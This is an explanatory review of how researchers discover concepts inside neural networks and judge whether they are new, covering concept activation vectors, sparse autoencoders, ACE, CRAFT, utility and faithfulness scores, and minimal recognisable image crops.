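# Scoring the novelty of concepts discovered in neural networks

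## What a concept in a neural network is and what can make it new

A neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "zebra". Training sets those numbers, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to recover the rules by looking inside the trained network, and much of their work is a search for concepts. A concept, in this sense, is a pattern that a network represents and a researcher can isolate. Ideally, a person or another network can then understand and use it.

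Many of the concepts that researchers have isolated are ordinary, such as stripes, fur or the colour red, but some researchers claim to have found concepts that people did not have before. This claim matters most where a network outperforms human experts, because the network may represent something the experts would benefit from learning. A novelty score quantifies the claim by measuring how poorly a reference set, which is some stated body of knowledge, data or labels, accounts for the concept.

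### Layers, activations and concept vectors

A neural network computes in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer turns a photograph's pixel values into a new list of numbers, each later layer transforms the previous layer's list, and the last layer gives one score for each class. The numbers a layer produces for one input are the layer's activations. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand activations for each photograph, and these can serve as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

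Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activations can be plotted on a graph. Photographs of a deckchair and a tiger, both striped, produce the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), while a lake and a loaf of bread produce (1, 3) and (2, 4). The striped photographs fall below the diagonal and the others above it. The direction that crosses the diagonal at a right angle, towards the striped photographs, is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length one. This direction is a concept vector for stripes, which neither neuron represents by itself. To score a new photograph, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the scaled vector and adds the results. A zebra at (5, 1) scores about 2.8, and a grey wall at (2, 2) scores zero.

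*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a standard tool, the concept activation vector. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The vector is the perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

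Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from a space whose axes are the network's own numbers to a space whose axes are human concepts. They acknowledge that such a function may leave parts of the network's space unexplained. Those parts are the natural place to look for a concept that people lack.

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) search for new chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero and call this assumption a strong one. They defend it by the range of networks and domains in which it has worked, but accept that they may miss concepts that are represented nonlinearly. A novelty score computed on vectors can miss these concepts too.

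### Testing for a known concept and extracting an unknown one

To build a concept activation vector for stripes, someone must already have the concept and be able to pick out pictures of stripes. The method is supervised, so it shows whether and where a network represents a concept that a person supplies. The results can reveal something surprising about the network, but the concept itself is not new. For example, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to one widely used classifier's decisions about the class "apron", although "female" was not among its training labels.

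Unsupervised methods start from the activations alone. The simplest is clustering, in which an algorithm such as k-means groups activations that lie close together, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews a version that clusters image segments. Matrix factorisation is more flexible. The researcher stacks the activations of many inputs into a large table and approximates it by the product of two smaller ones. The first holds a short list of directions, and the second records how much of each direction every input contains. In non-negative matrix factorisation, these amounts cannot be negative.

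A sparse autoencoder takes the same idea further. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and its task is to rewrite each list of activations as a few active features out of a very large stock. In a common form, with $x$ for the activations of one input, its equations are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

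$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ belongs to one feature, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how strongly the input matches that feature. The offset $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the threshold for the feature to switch on, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The list $z$ holds one number per feature, and most of these numbers are zero once training has succeeded.

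The decoder rebuilds the activations from $z$. Its matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has one column per feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those columns, each weighted by its entry in $z$, plus a fixed offset. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the columns as the directions into which the autoencoder decomposes the activations. Each column is thus a concept vector obtained without anyone specifying the concept in advance.

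The last line is the loss, which training minimises. Its first term penalises any difference between the reconstruction and the original, which keeps the features tied to what the layer computed. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$ and so penalises explanations that spread over many features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a variant that drops this penalty and instead keeps the $K$ largest entries, setting the rest to zero. They justify sparsity by noting that a whole dataset may span very many concepts, while a single sentence or image usually contains few of them.

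*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an autoencoder that represented the 768 activations for each patch of an aircraft photograph with 8,192 possible features. On images not used in training, its reconstructions accounted for 99.78% of the variance in the activations.

That figure measures fidelity, which is easier to achieve than meaning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a low training loss does not make the features interpretable. It adds that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A network trained on images where only zebras have stripes may yield a single direction for stripes and horse shape, and a researcher could easily mistake this combination of familiar concepts for a new one. Less extreme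 overlap also causes problems. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that autoencoders which compute their features in a single pass have difficulty when the directions of different concepts are very similar.

An autoencoder returns a numbered set of directions without names. To name one, a person or, often, a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and decides what they have in common. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that a handful of examples never settles what the concept is. A person may recognise an aeroplane in the active region of a photograph, while the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This mismatch can lead people to give a strange concept a familiar name, or to mistake a familiar concept for a strange one.

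### Five senses of "new"

Researchers who call a concept new may mean quite different things by it, and the weaker meanings are much easier to satisfy.

In the mildest sense, a concept is new if the researcher did not specify it beforehand. Anything an unsupervised method finds is new in this sense, even a familiar concept such as stripes. Peng and colleagues, who recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering "unknown" concepts, explain in a footnote that "unknown" means the researcher could not have named the particular concept that answers the question. The concept may be well understood once revealed. In their example, a researcher who already understands surprise does not know that surprise in a headline predicts the number of clicks. This discovery may be valuable, but it relates a familiar concept to an outcome and does not introduce a new concept.

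A concept may also be absent from a list of labels. Räz discusses network dissection, a method that finds the image region to which a neuron responds most and matches it to the closest region marked out by an image-labelling program. Its inventors used it to find an aeroplane detector in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. But the program has a fixed vocabulary, so a neuron that detects a concept outside it gets the nearest available label or none. A failed match is therefore some evidence of novelty, but the vocabulary may just lack a word for something ordinary, such as gravel.

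Saying that a concept is absent from human-made data is a stronger claim. AlphaZero is the clearest test case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut and colleagues could therefore test whether a concept's vector fits activations from AlphaZero's own games better than activations from games between people. But game records capture only part of what players know. An idea will rarely appear in them if grandmasters have considered and rejected it, or if they understand it but rarely get the chance to use it.

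A concept may also be unknown to experts. Schut and colleagues draw machine knowledge and human knowledge as two overlapping circles, $M$ and $H$. They say most interpretability work stays within the overlap, but they are interested in $M - H$, the machine knowledge that humans lack. It includes both new concepts and new connections between existing concepts. Their example is move 37 in the match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators. Nobody can search $H$ directly, so a researcher who wants to show that a concept lies outside it has to use a proxy, such as a database of games, a list of terms or the judgement of four grandmasters.

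Finally, a concept may be new in the sense that no existing words express it. This sense neither implies the others nor follows from them. A craftsman can recognise a fault in wood that the trade has no term for, so a concept without a word can be old. A new concept can also be easy to put into words if it joins two familiar ideas that nobody had joined before. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that communicating the contents of $M - H$ may require new language, and they avoid the need for it by showing players example positions instead of descriptions.

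### Why a novelty score needs a reference set

The two-neuron layer shows how far a score depends on the comparison. One simple way to score a concept vector is to rebuild it as well as possible from directions found in the reference set and to measure what is left over. Suppose that the photographs in the reference set differ from one another only in the first neuron. The best approximation to the stripes vector (0.71, −0.71) is then (0.71, 0), and half of the vector's squared length remains unexplained. Now add photographs that also differ in the second neuron. The remainder falls to zero, and stripes are no longer new. The network has not changed and neither has the vector. (The score for AlphaZero's concepts compares two remainders of this kind.)

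The same point applies to colour words outside neural networks. Räz describes research in which speakers of different languages named the chips on a standard palette. The languages divided the palette differently, mainly because they had different numbers of colour terms. A boundary between green and blue would be new relative to the vocabulary of a language with one word for both, but not relative to English.

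The reference set can be a system's earlier attempts rather than human knowledge. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) evaluates software agents built on language models on machine-learning problems, comparing the ideas in each attempt with those in the attempts before it. One score rises with an idea's distance in meaning from the nearest earlier idea, and a stricter one measures the share of ideas that have never occurred before. By these measures, a technique that programmers know well is new the first time an agent tries it. The paper also warns that without a standard vocabulary of concepts, such scores are highly sensitive to how the concepts are extracted, and random variation in the extraction can distort them. This warning applies beyond the evaluation of agents.

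Leftover-based scores also cannot detect new combinations of known concepts. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which concerns research proposals, treats novelty as divergence from the existing literature and includes combinations of known elements that nobody had combined. But a concept vector that is a weighted sum of known directions can be rebuilt from them exactly. Its remainder is zero, so the score would class the new combination as an old concept.

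The opposite error, giving a high novelty score to a direction that represents nothing, is worse. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the reference set accounts for 100 of them. A random direction will on average have 90% of its squared length left unexplained, a larger share than most meaningful concepts would have.

### What else a claim of novelty has to meet

The network has to use the concept. A classifier can often find a direction for something in the activations without that direction having any effect on the output. Kim and colleagues test for an effect by taking a small step from an image's activations along the concept vector $v$ and watching the score $h_k$ of class $k$:

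$$S = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activations of image $x$, and the gradient $\nabla h_k$ is how fast the class score changes with each of them. If the zebra score in the invented layer rises by 2 for every unit of the first neuron and falls by 1 for every unit of the second, moving along the stripes vector raises it at a rate of about 2.1. The share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive summarizes the whole class in one figure. To test this figure, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions to find out which networks had depended on them, and the figure closely matched what they found.

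A test based on concept vectors can mistake one concept for another that is correlated with it. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that relies only on whether an animal is black or white, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and for colour will lie close together, so the test may wrongly indicate that the model uses "cat". Researchers can check this by changing the animal, keeping the colour fixed, and comparing the outputs. This is harder for a new concept, because a researcher who cannot say what the concept is will have trouble changing it alone.

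The concept must not be noise. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a concept activation vector, because a classifier will always draw some boundary. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value expected for a meaningless concept. This check removed "dotted", which had appeared important for zebras in one layer of an image classifier. Testing whether a concept helps prediction can't replace this check because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, even a random direction in the activations carries some information about the label. Räz mentions the possibility that some of what a network learns may be artefacts that do help it predict. Such artefacts would pass both a test for noise and a test for usefulness.

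Someone must also be able to understand the concept or use it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value for an input is some function of the machine, and gives "neuron 1383 fires" as an example of one that is very foreign to humans. By that definition, every network contains many concepts that no human has had, and nearly all of them are uninteresting. The paper's test of understanding is whether a person can predict the concept on new examples, such as unfamiliar chess positions. When there is no known right answer to check against, it uses results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

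Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and leaves out irrelevant information. For example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. A concept can also be taught to another network, so researchers can discard unteachable candidates before asking a grandmaster to study them.

A pattern that no learner can pick up may still be real and drive the network's output. Räz accepts that some of what a layer represents may be inaccessible to people, and he calls it non-conceptual content. This definition leaves the patterns most foreign to people out of the count of new concepts, so a short list of new concepts is weak evidence that people understand the rest of what the network represents.

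## Image classifiers: concepts built from image pieces and judged by people

Researchers who look for concepts in image classifiers usually begin by cutting photographs into pieces, so that each piece can show a single thing, such as a wheel. An algorithm groups the pieces by the activations they produce, and people then judge whether the groups make sense. The best-known methods are ACE and CRAFT. Neither includes a novelty score, but they supply the candidate concepts that such a score would rank, and their quality tests influence which candidates remain.

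### ACE: segments, clusters and a ranking

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) presented ACE, a method for finding concepts that nobody had specified in advance. ACE takes a trained classifier and photographs of one class, and returns a ranked list of concepts for that class. They applied it to Inception-V3, a widely used classifier, and to 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

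The procedure starts with 50 photographs of a class, such as police vans. A segmentation algorithm divides each photograph into patches of similar pixels at three levels of detail, producing 15, 50 and 80 patches. The different sizes are meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This gives 145 patches per photograph and 7,250 for the class.

ACE then resizes each segment to fit the classifier's input, fills any remaining space with grey, and runs it through the network up to one of the later layers. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers before choosing this one, since earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones are better at matching objects.

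K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 clusters by their activations, and ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each. It also discards clusters that are very small or whose segments come from only a few photographs. For example, a lawn in one photograph of a police van may yield many similar segments that form a tight cluster, even though grass is not common in photographs of police vans.

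Finally, ACE ranks the remaining clusters by importance. It uses the segments in each cluster as example pictures for a concept activation vector, then uses Kim and colleagues' score to measure how consistently the concept pushes the network towards predicting the class. For police vans, the "Police" lettering was important but the asphalt under the van was not.

Some of the rankings were surprising. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in 48. The jerseys' importance is a discovery about the network, but people already have the concept of a jersey.

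To check the rankings, they took 1,000 photographs that the network had not trained on and removed concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly before. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the correct class. The concepts therefore strongly affect the output, even when their segments are not arranged to form an object.

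### Spotting the odd one out and naming the rest

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each concept to be coherent, meaning that its examples look alike and differ from those of other concepts. They also wanted concepts to be meaningful, which includes different people attaching similar meanings to them. They tested both properties in experiments with people.

In the coherence test, 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others correctly, so ACE's clusters were at least as coherent as the hand-labelled ones.

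In the test of meaning, 30 participants chose between four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

Participants thus agreed on names much less often than they spotted the odd one out. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They seem to have had a minor disagreement about how much of the body the concept covers. But answers would also vary if no word fitted the concept, and counting the most common word would not distinguish the two cases.

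A correct answer in the odd-one-out test is ambiguous too. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* describes a similar study from 2025, in which 72 users each answered 18 questions. They looked for the intruder among five images, chose a further image to go with four others, and named concepts in one or two words. In one sample question, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a user can find it without having the network's concept in mind.

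### CRAFT: crops and concepts that add up

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, although a patch that shows a saw blade against a tree trunk seems to belong in two. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lists this as a weakness, along with the filling around each segment, which may affect the activations, and the information lost when ACE discards outliers. CRAFT uses rectangular crops instead of segments, and non-negative matrix factorisation instead of clustering.

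CRAFT begins with the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the network is right, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts crops out of these images and enlarges them to fill the input. Modern classifiers often see crops during training, so the crops should disturb the activations less than a segment surrounded by grey. The activations of $n$ crops in a layer with $p$ neurons form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and the method requires all of them to be zero or positive. CRAFT then solves

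$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

The expression to be minimised is the sum of squared differences between $A$ and the product of the two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and CRAFT finds the concepts "saw blade" at (2, 1, 0) and "tree trunk" at (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (2, 3, 6) then contains one unit of saw blade and two units of tree trunk, because (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6). K-means would assign the crop to only one cluster. No entry can be negative, so a crop can never be "tree trunk minus saw blade", and its row lists how much of each concept it contains.

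The factorisation is generally not unique, and the usual algorithm only guarantees a solution that small changes cannot improve. Another run on the same crops may therefore return somewhat different concept vectors. Anyone who computes a novelty score from these vectors should check that the score stays about the same when the factorisation is rerun.

To rank its concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers between zero and one, rebuilds the activations, and lets the later layers compute the output $Y$. It repeats this many times and calculates a total Sobol index for each concept $i$:

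$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}\!\left(Y \mid M_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is all the other multipliers. The numerator is the output variance that remains, on average, when only $M_i$ can vary. The denominator is the total variance. If the output were three times the multiplier for saw blade plus the multiplier for tree trunk, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. This index covers large changes and interactions between concepts, while the score of Kim and colleagues depends on very small steps in the activations.

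In the last step, CRAFT draws a heat map for each concept, showing how the amount of that concept in an image depends on each region. Ordinary heat maps, also called attribution maps, show which regions influenced a decision but not what the network detected there. Fel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT's maps mark one region for "dirt" and another for "ski pants", which people often wear when shoveling snow from a driveway.

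CRAFT can also split a concept that people find hard to understand. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network has merged fewer details. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, who looked for the intruder among five crops. Experts found it 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, while guessing would have given 20%. With the split concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement was not statistically significant. The intruder always came from the same class as the other crops, which makes the test hard and may partly explain why the scores were lower than ACE's 99%.

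### The utility score

People can find a concept coherent and agree on its name without understanding the network any better. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed to measure understanding by prediction. Participants study some images together with the network's answers, and some participants also see explanations. All of them then predict the network's answers for new images without any explanations to help them. The utility score compares the two groups:

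$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without explanations}}$$

A prediction counts as accurate if it matches the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Each of the three sessions has five training images and seven test images. Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve across sessions, but Fel and colleagues describe it as the average accuracy over the sessions divided by the average baseline. The published figures fit the second description.

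If people who trained with explanations predict 66% of the network's answers, and people who trained without them predict 55%, the utility is 0.66 / 0.55 = 1.2. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means people would have done better without them.

Colin and colleagues removed the explanations from the test because an explanation might give away the answer. A heat map that was simply red for one class and blue for the other would allow perfect predictions without teaching anyone how the classifier works. They also gave a control group heat maps that had nothing to do with the network, in case people just pay more attention when there is more to look at. In all, they recruited 1,150 people online and used about 30 for each condition in each of three tasks:

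- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier relies on the background, such as snow or grass, and is wrong about half of the images shown.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguishes two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the shape of the leaf, so participants have to notice details such as veins or margins.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** The classifier is again wrong about half of the images, and participants have to work out why.

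Fel and colleagues later tested ACE and CRAFT with the same procedure. They also tested a version of CRAFT that showed participants the concepts without the heat maps.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated heat map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best of six attribution methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
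| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was most useful for huskies and wolves. Participants who trained with it predicted 94% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62% for those without explanations. The concepts alone accounted for most of this gain. On the leaves, the full version did only slightly better than the best attribution method, and the concepts alone did slightly worse.

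Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without help. Unaided, people predicted 75% of the answers for leaves, so perfect predictions would score only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for huskies and wolves. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction that CRAFT closed, which was about 86% for huskies and wolves and 44% for leaves.

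No explanation helped with the foxes. Participants who had trained with CRAFT averaged 52%, close to chance. Colin and colleagues had suggested that attribution maps fail on this task because the regions they highlight look similar in both species, so people also need to know what the network detects there. CRAFT was designed to provide that information, but it didn't help either. Its concepts may have been too coarse to separate two kinds of fox ear.

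Other researchers have since adopted the procedure. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports that its method was significantly more useful than ACE or CRAFT in a second task that replaced the leaves with otters and beavers.

### Whether the concepts match the computation

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the network performs. Colin and colleagues found that attribution methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful and, if anything, slightly less so. They measured faithfulness by deletion, which means removing what the explanation marks as important and measuring how far the class score falls. Ghorbani and colleagues and Fel and colleagues used versions of the same test to support their concepts.

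*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that deletion is unreliable. Nobody knows how to remove exactly one concept, because setting it to zero may leave traces of it or damage others. The altered activations may also be unlike any a real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on them.

Their alternative is to calculate the network's output from the explanation alone. For each class $c$, they multiply the amount of each concept in the image by its stated importance and add up the results:

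$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, P_{c,k}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the image's final-layer activations, $P_{c,k}(h)$ is the amount of the class's concept $k$, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its importance. They keep the formula this simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader of the explanation would have to do. They then convert the results into class probabilities and compare them with the network's own. The error is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

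Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. An explanation built from the network's own final weights had an error of 0, and one with random concepts and random importances had an error of 0.883. An older measure wrongly scored the random explanation higher, at 98% of images matching the network's answer, compared with 9% for the perfect one. That measure trains an extra network to turn concepts into outputs, and this network can apparently do well with random directions.

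They then compared seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195. The top class in CRAFT's explanations matched the network's for 90.6% of images, but their error was 0.878, almost as high as the random explanation's. This can happen if the explanation puts that class only narrowly ahead where the network is confident.

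The measure puts CRAFT at some disadvantage, because CRAFT finds the concepts for a class using only images of that class, while Kumar and Ahuja apply those concepts to images of every class. They name this as one cause of the large errors. Someone who only wants to know why a network calls certain images chain saws may not care how the chain-saw concepts behave on photographs of pianos. The measure also covers only the final layer, and the benchmark did not include ACE. The result shows that a short list of concepts and importances can look convincing while leaving out much of the computation, but not that CRAFT's concepts are irrelevant to the network's decisions.

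The part left out matters for novelty because it may contain unfamiliar concepts. Three of the seven methods account for the class scores only by adding a remainder that nobody can interpret, and users never see it in the explanation.

### The choice of dataset and the number of concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined methods that start from known concepts, including concept activation vectors. It kept the network and method fixed and changed only the labelled images used to produce the explanation, which came from either ADE20k or Pascal. With ADE20k, the explanation for the class "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, it consisted of plaything and road. Of 123 neurons labelled with both collections, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with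 Pascal.

They computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.078, even though the vectors were good at recognising their concepts. For "ceiling", the similarity was 0.267. A novelty score based on how much of one vector cannot be rebuilt from the other would count 93% of the "ceiling" vector's squared length as unexplained, so it would class ceilings as almost entirely new. Before trusting such a score, a researcher should therefore test it on an ordinary concept whose vector comes from a different set of images.

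Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They asked 125 participants to mark which concepts from a list were present in an image and then to guess which of four classes the network had chosen. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, 61% when it had 16 and 57% when it had 32. They guessed the network's choice correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the list's length, only slightly better than the 60% achieved by people who saw example images and no concepts. Most participants preferred between 8 and 32 concepts, and the paper recommends 32 as an upper limit.

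Such a limit makes sense for an explanation that someone has to read, but in a search for new concepts it could exclude the interesting ones, because familiar concepts such as wheels and jerseys may fill all the places. The participants also made these errors with familiar, named concepts, and they would probably find unfamiliar ones harder.

### Why familiar concepts score better

Many of the choices described so far make it harder to find concepts that people lack. The clearest case is ACE's requirement that the examples of a concept look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues admit that some of ACE's clusters seem less coherent, and they suggest as one possible reason that "things that are similar to the neural network are not similar to humans". They list this as a drawback, but a concept that is new to people could look like such a cluster. CRAFT's remedy for a concept that people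 do not understand is to split it, and a researcher who keeps splitting may end up with familiar fragments of an unfamiliar concept.

Some evidence suggests that ACE did not miss much in this way. None of the incoherent clusters was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. But the classifier learned from human labels for ordinary objects, so one would expect it to rely mostly on familiar parts and textures. A network that outperforms experts might give a different result.

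Requiring examples to look alike also penalizes abstract concepts. Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, search for images that share an idea such as an "exploration journey", which depends more on activity and context than on appearance. They want the images for a concept to be consistent but varied, and note that these aims can conflict. Someone looking for the odd one out among varied images may well fail, even if the images have something in common.

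Naming tests are a worse guide to novelty, since people can only agree on a word they already have. Automatic naming can hide this problem by giving a familiar name to a concept outside the vocabulary, as with network dissection. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a procedure that scores 20,000 common English words against each concept it finds and assigns the best match. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) is limited from the start to concepts that someone can describe. It collects verbal descriptions of a class, such as "floppy ears", looks for them in the images, and keeps those that occur often and cover enough of the object.

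An unfamiliar concept has a better chance of scoring well on utility, because participants do not have to name it. They could learn to recognise a strange pattern from examples and use it to predict the network's answers. But the score still depends on what people can see, so showing them a crop they cannot recognise may not help them, even if the network uses that crop to classify the image.

A high utility score is not evidence of novelty either. CRAFT's best result, 1.53, came from a classifier that relied on snow in the background, a concept people already know. The leaf task is closer to a search for new concepts, because Colin and colleagues chose it to test whether explanations can help people learn a strategy that the network discovered. But their participants were laypeople, so an explanation that taught them to look at a leaf's veins would score well even if every botanist already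 does so. To show that the strategy was new, researchers would have to compare it with what botanists know. They could also test whether learning the concept makes experts better at the task itself, rather than at predicting the network's output.

The utility score also applies to a whole set of concepts, so CRAFT's 1.15 on the leaves could come from one useful concept or from several. A researcher looking for novelty would want to assess each concept separately, especially one that people use successfully but cannot agree on a name for. Ghorbani and colleagues measured agreement on names, and Fel and colleagues measured utility, but neither paper reports both for the same concept.

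## Cropped parts of real images that networks recognise and people do not

If a network can identify an object from a small crop in which people cannot recognise it, the crop may contain a pattern that people have not learned to use. CRAFT extracts concepts from crops, whereas vision scientists use crops to measure how little of a photograph a person or a network needs, and how much recognition suffers when a little more is removed. Their results show that a comparison between people and networks can easily depend on who chose the crops.

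### Shrinking photographs until people fail

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard procedure in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. They started with ten photographs of things such as an eagle and a pair of glasses. If at least half of the participants recognised the object in a photograph, they made slightly reduced versions of it. Some kept one corner and lost 20% of the view, and another kept the whole view at 20% lower resolution. They then repeated this with the versions that people still recognised.

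The search ended at a crop that most people recognised although they failed on every reduced version of it. Such a crop is a minimal recognisable crop, and some are only about ten pixels across. The recognition gap is the drop at this last step:

$$\text{gap} = p(\text{minimal crop}) - p(\text{reduced crop})$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who recognise the object. If 90% recognise the minimal crop and 20% recognise the reduced one, the gap is 0.7. Ullman and colleagues found an average gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision models of the time, tested on the same crops. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes critical for recognition that the models lacked.

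Part of the human gap comes from how they calculated it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, learned from correspondence that the average covered only minimal crops that more than 65% of people recognised and reduced crops that fewer than 20% recognised. This selection guaranteed a human gap of at least 0.45 for every pair but set no minimum for the machine gap.

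### Crops chosen by a machine

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for sharp drops in the networks' own recognition. A computer can test every possible crop of a photograph, which people could never do. Using 500 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, they fixed a crop size and recorded whether each classifier was right about each square crop of that size. They then looked for places where shifting the crop by one pixel, or shortening its side by two, reversed the result.

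A crop is called a fragile recognition image if a tiny change to it changes whether the network recognises the object. The loose definition requires at least one of the possible tiny changes to have this effect, and the strict definition requires all of them to. The strict definition for reductions of the crop is the closest match to a human minimal crop.

Fragile crops were common. For ResNet, the most fragile of the three classifiers, almost 8% of crops with a side one fifth as long as the photograph's shorter side were fragile in the loose sense when reduced, and about 0.4% were fragile in the strict sense. Even among crops that covered most of the photograph, nearly 2% were fragile in the loose sense.

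The researchers also showed people 40 fragile crops and their slightly reduced versions, with a separate group of 20 for each version. Human accuracy differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence in the right class differed by 56. People therefore found the two versions about equally easy or hard, but this does not show that they failed to recognise the crops. Fragile crops are crops on which a network is unstable, and only some of them may be crops that a network recognises and people do not.

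In six of the photographs from the 2016 experiment, the minimal crops for networks and for people also hardly overlapped in location. Networks had an average of 13.4 per photograph and people had 5.3. The human crops centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head or wing, while the networks' crops could consist mostly of background.

Funke and colleagues then repeated the original search, replacing the participants with BagNet-33, a network that can classify images as small as 33 by 33 pixels. They started from the whole photograph, tried the reduced versions, kept the one that gave the highest probability for the right class, and continued until every reduced version gave a probability below 0.5. They compared each minimal crop with its best reduced version, which was a harder test than the 2016 study's comparison with the worst. The network's average gap on the 2016 photographs was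 0.99.

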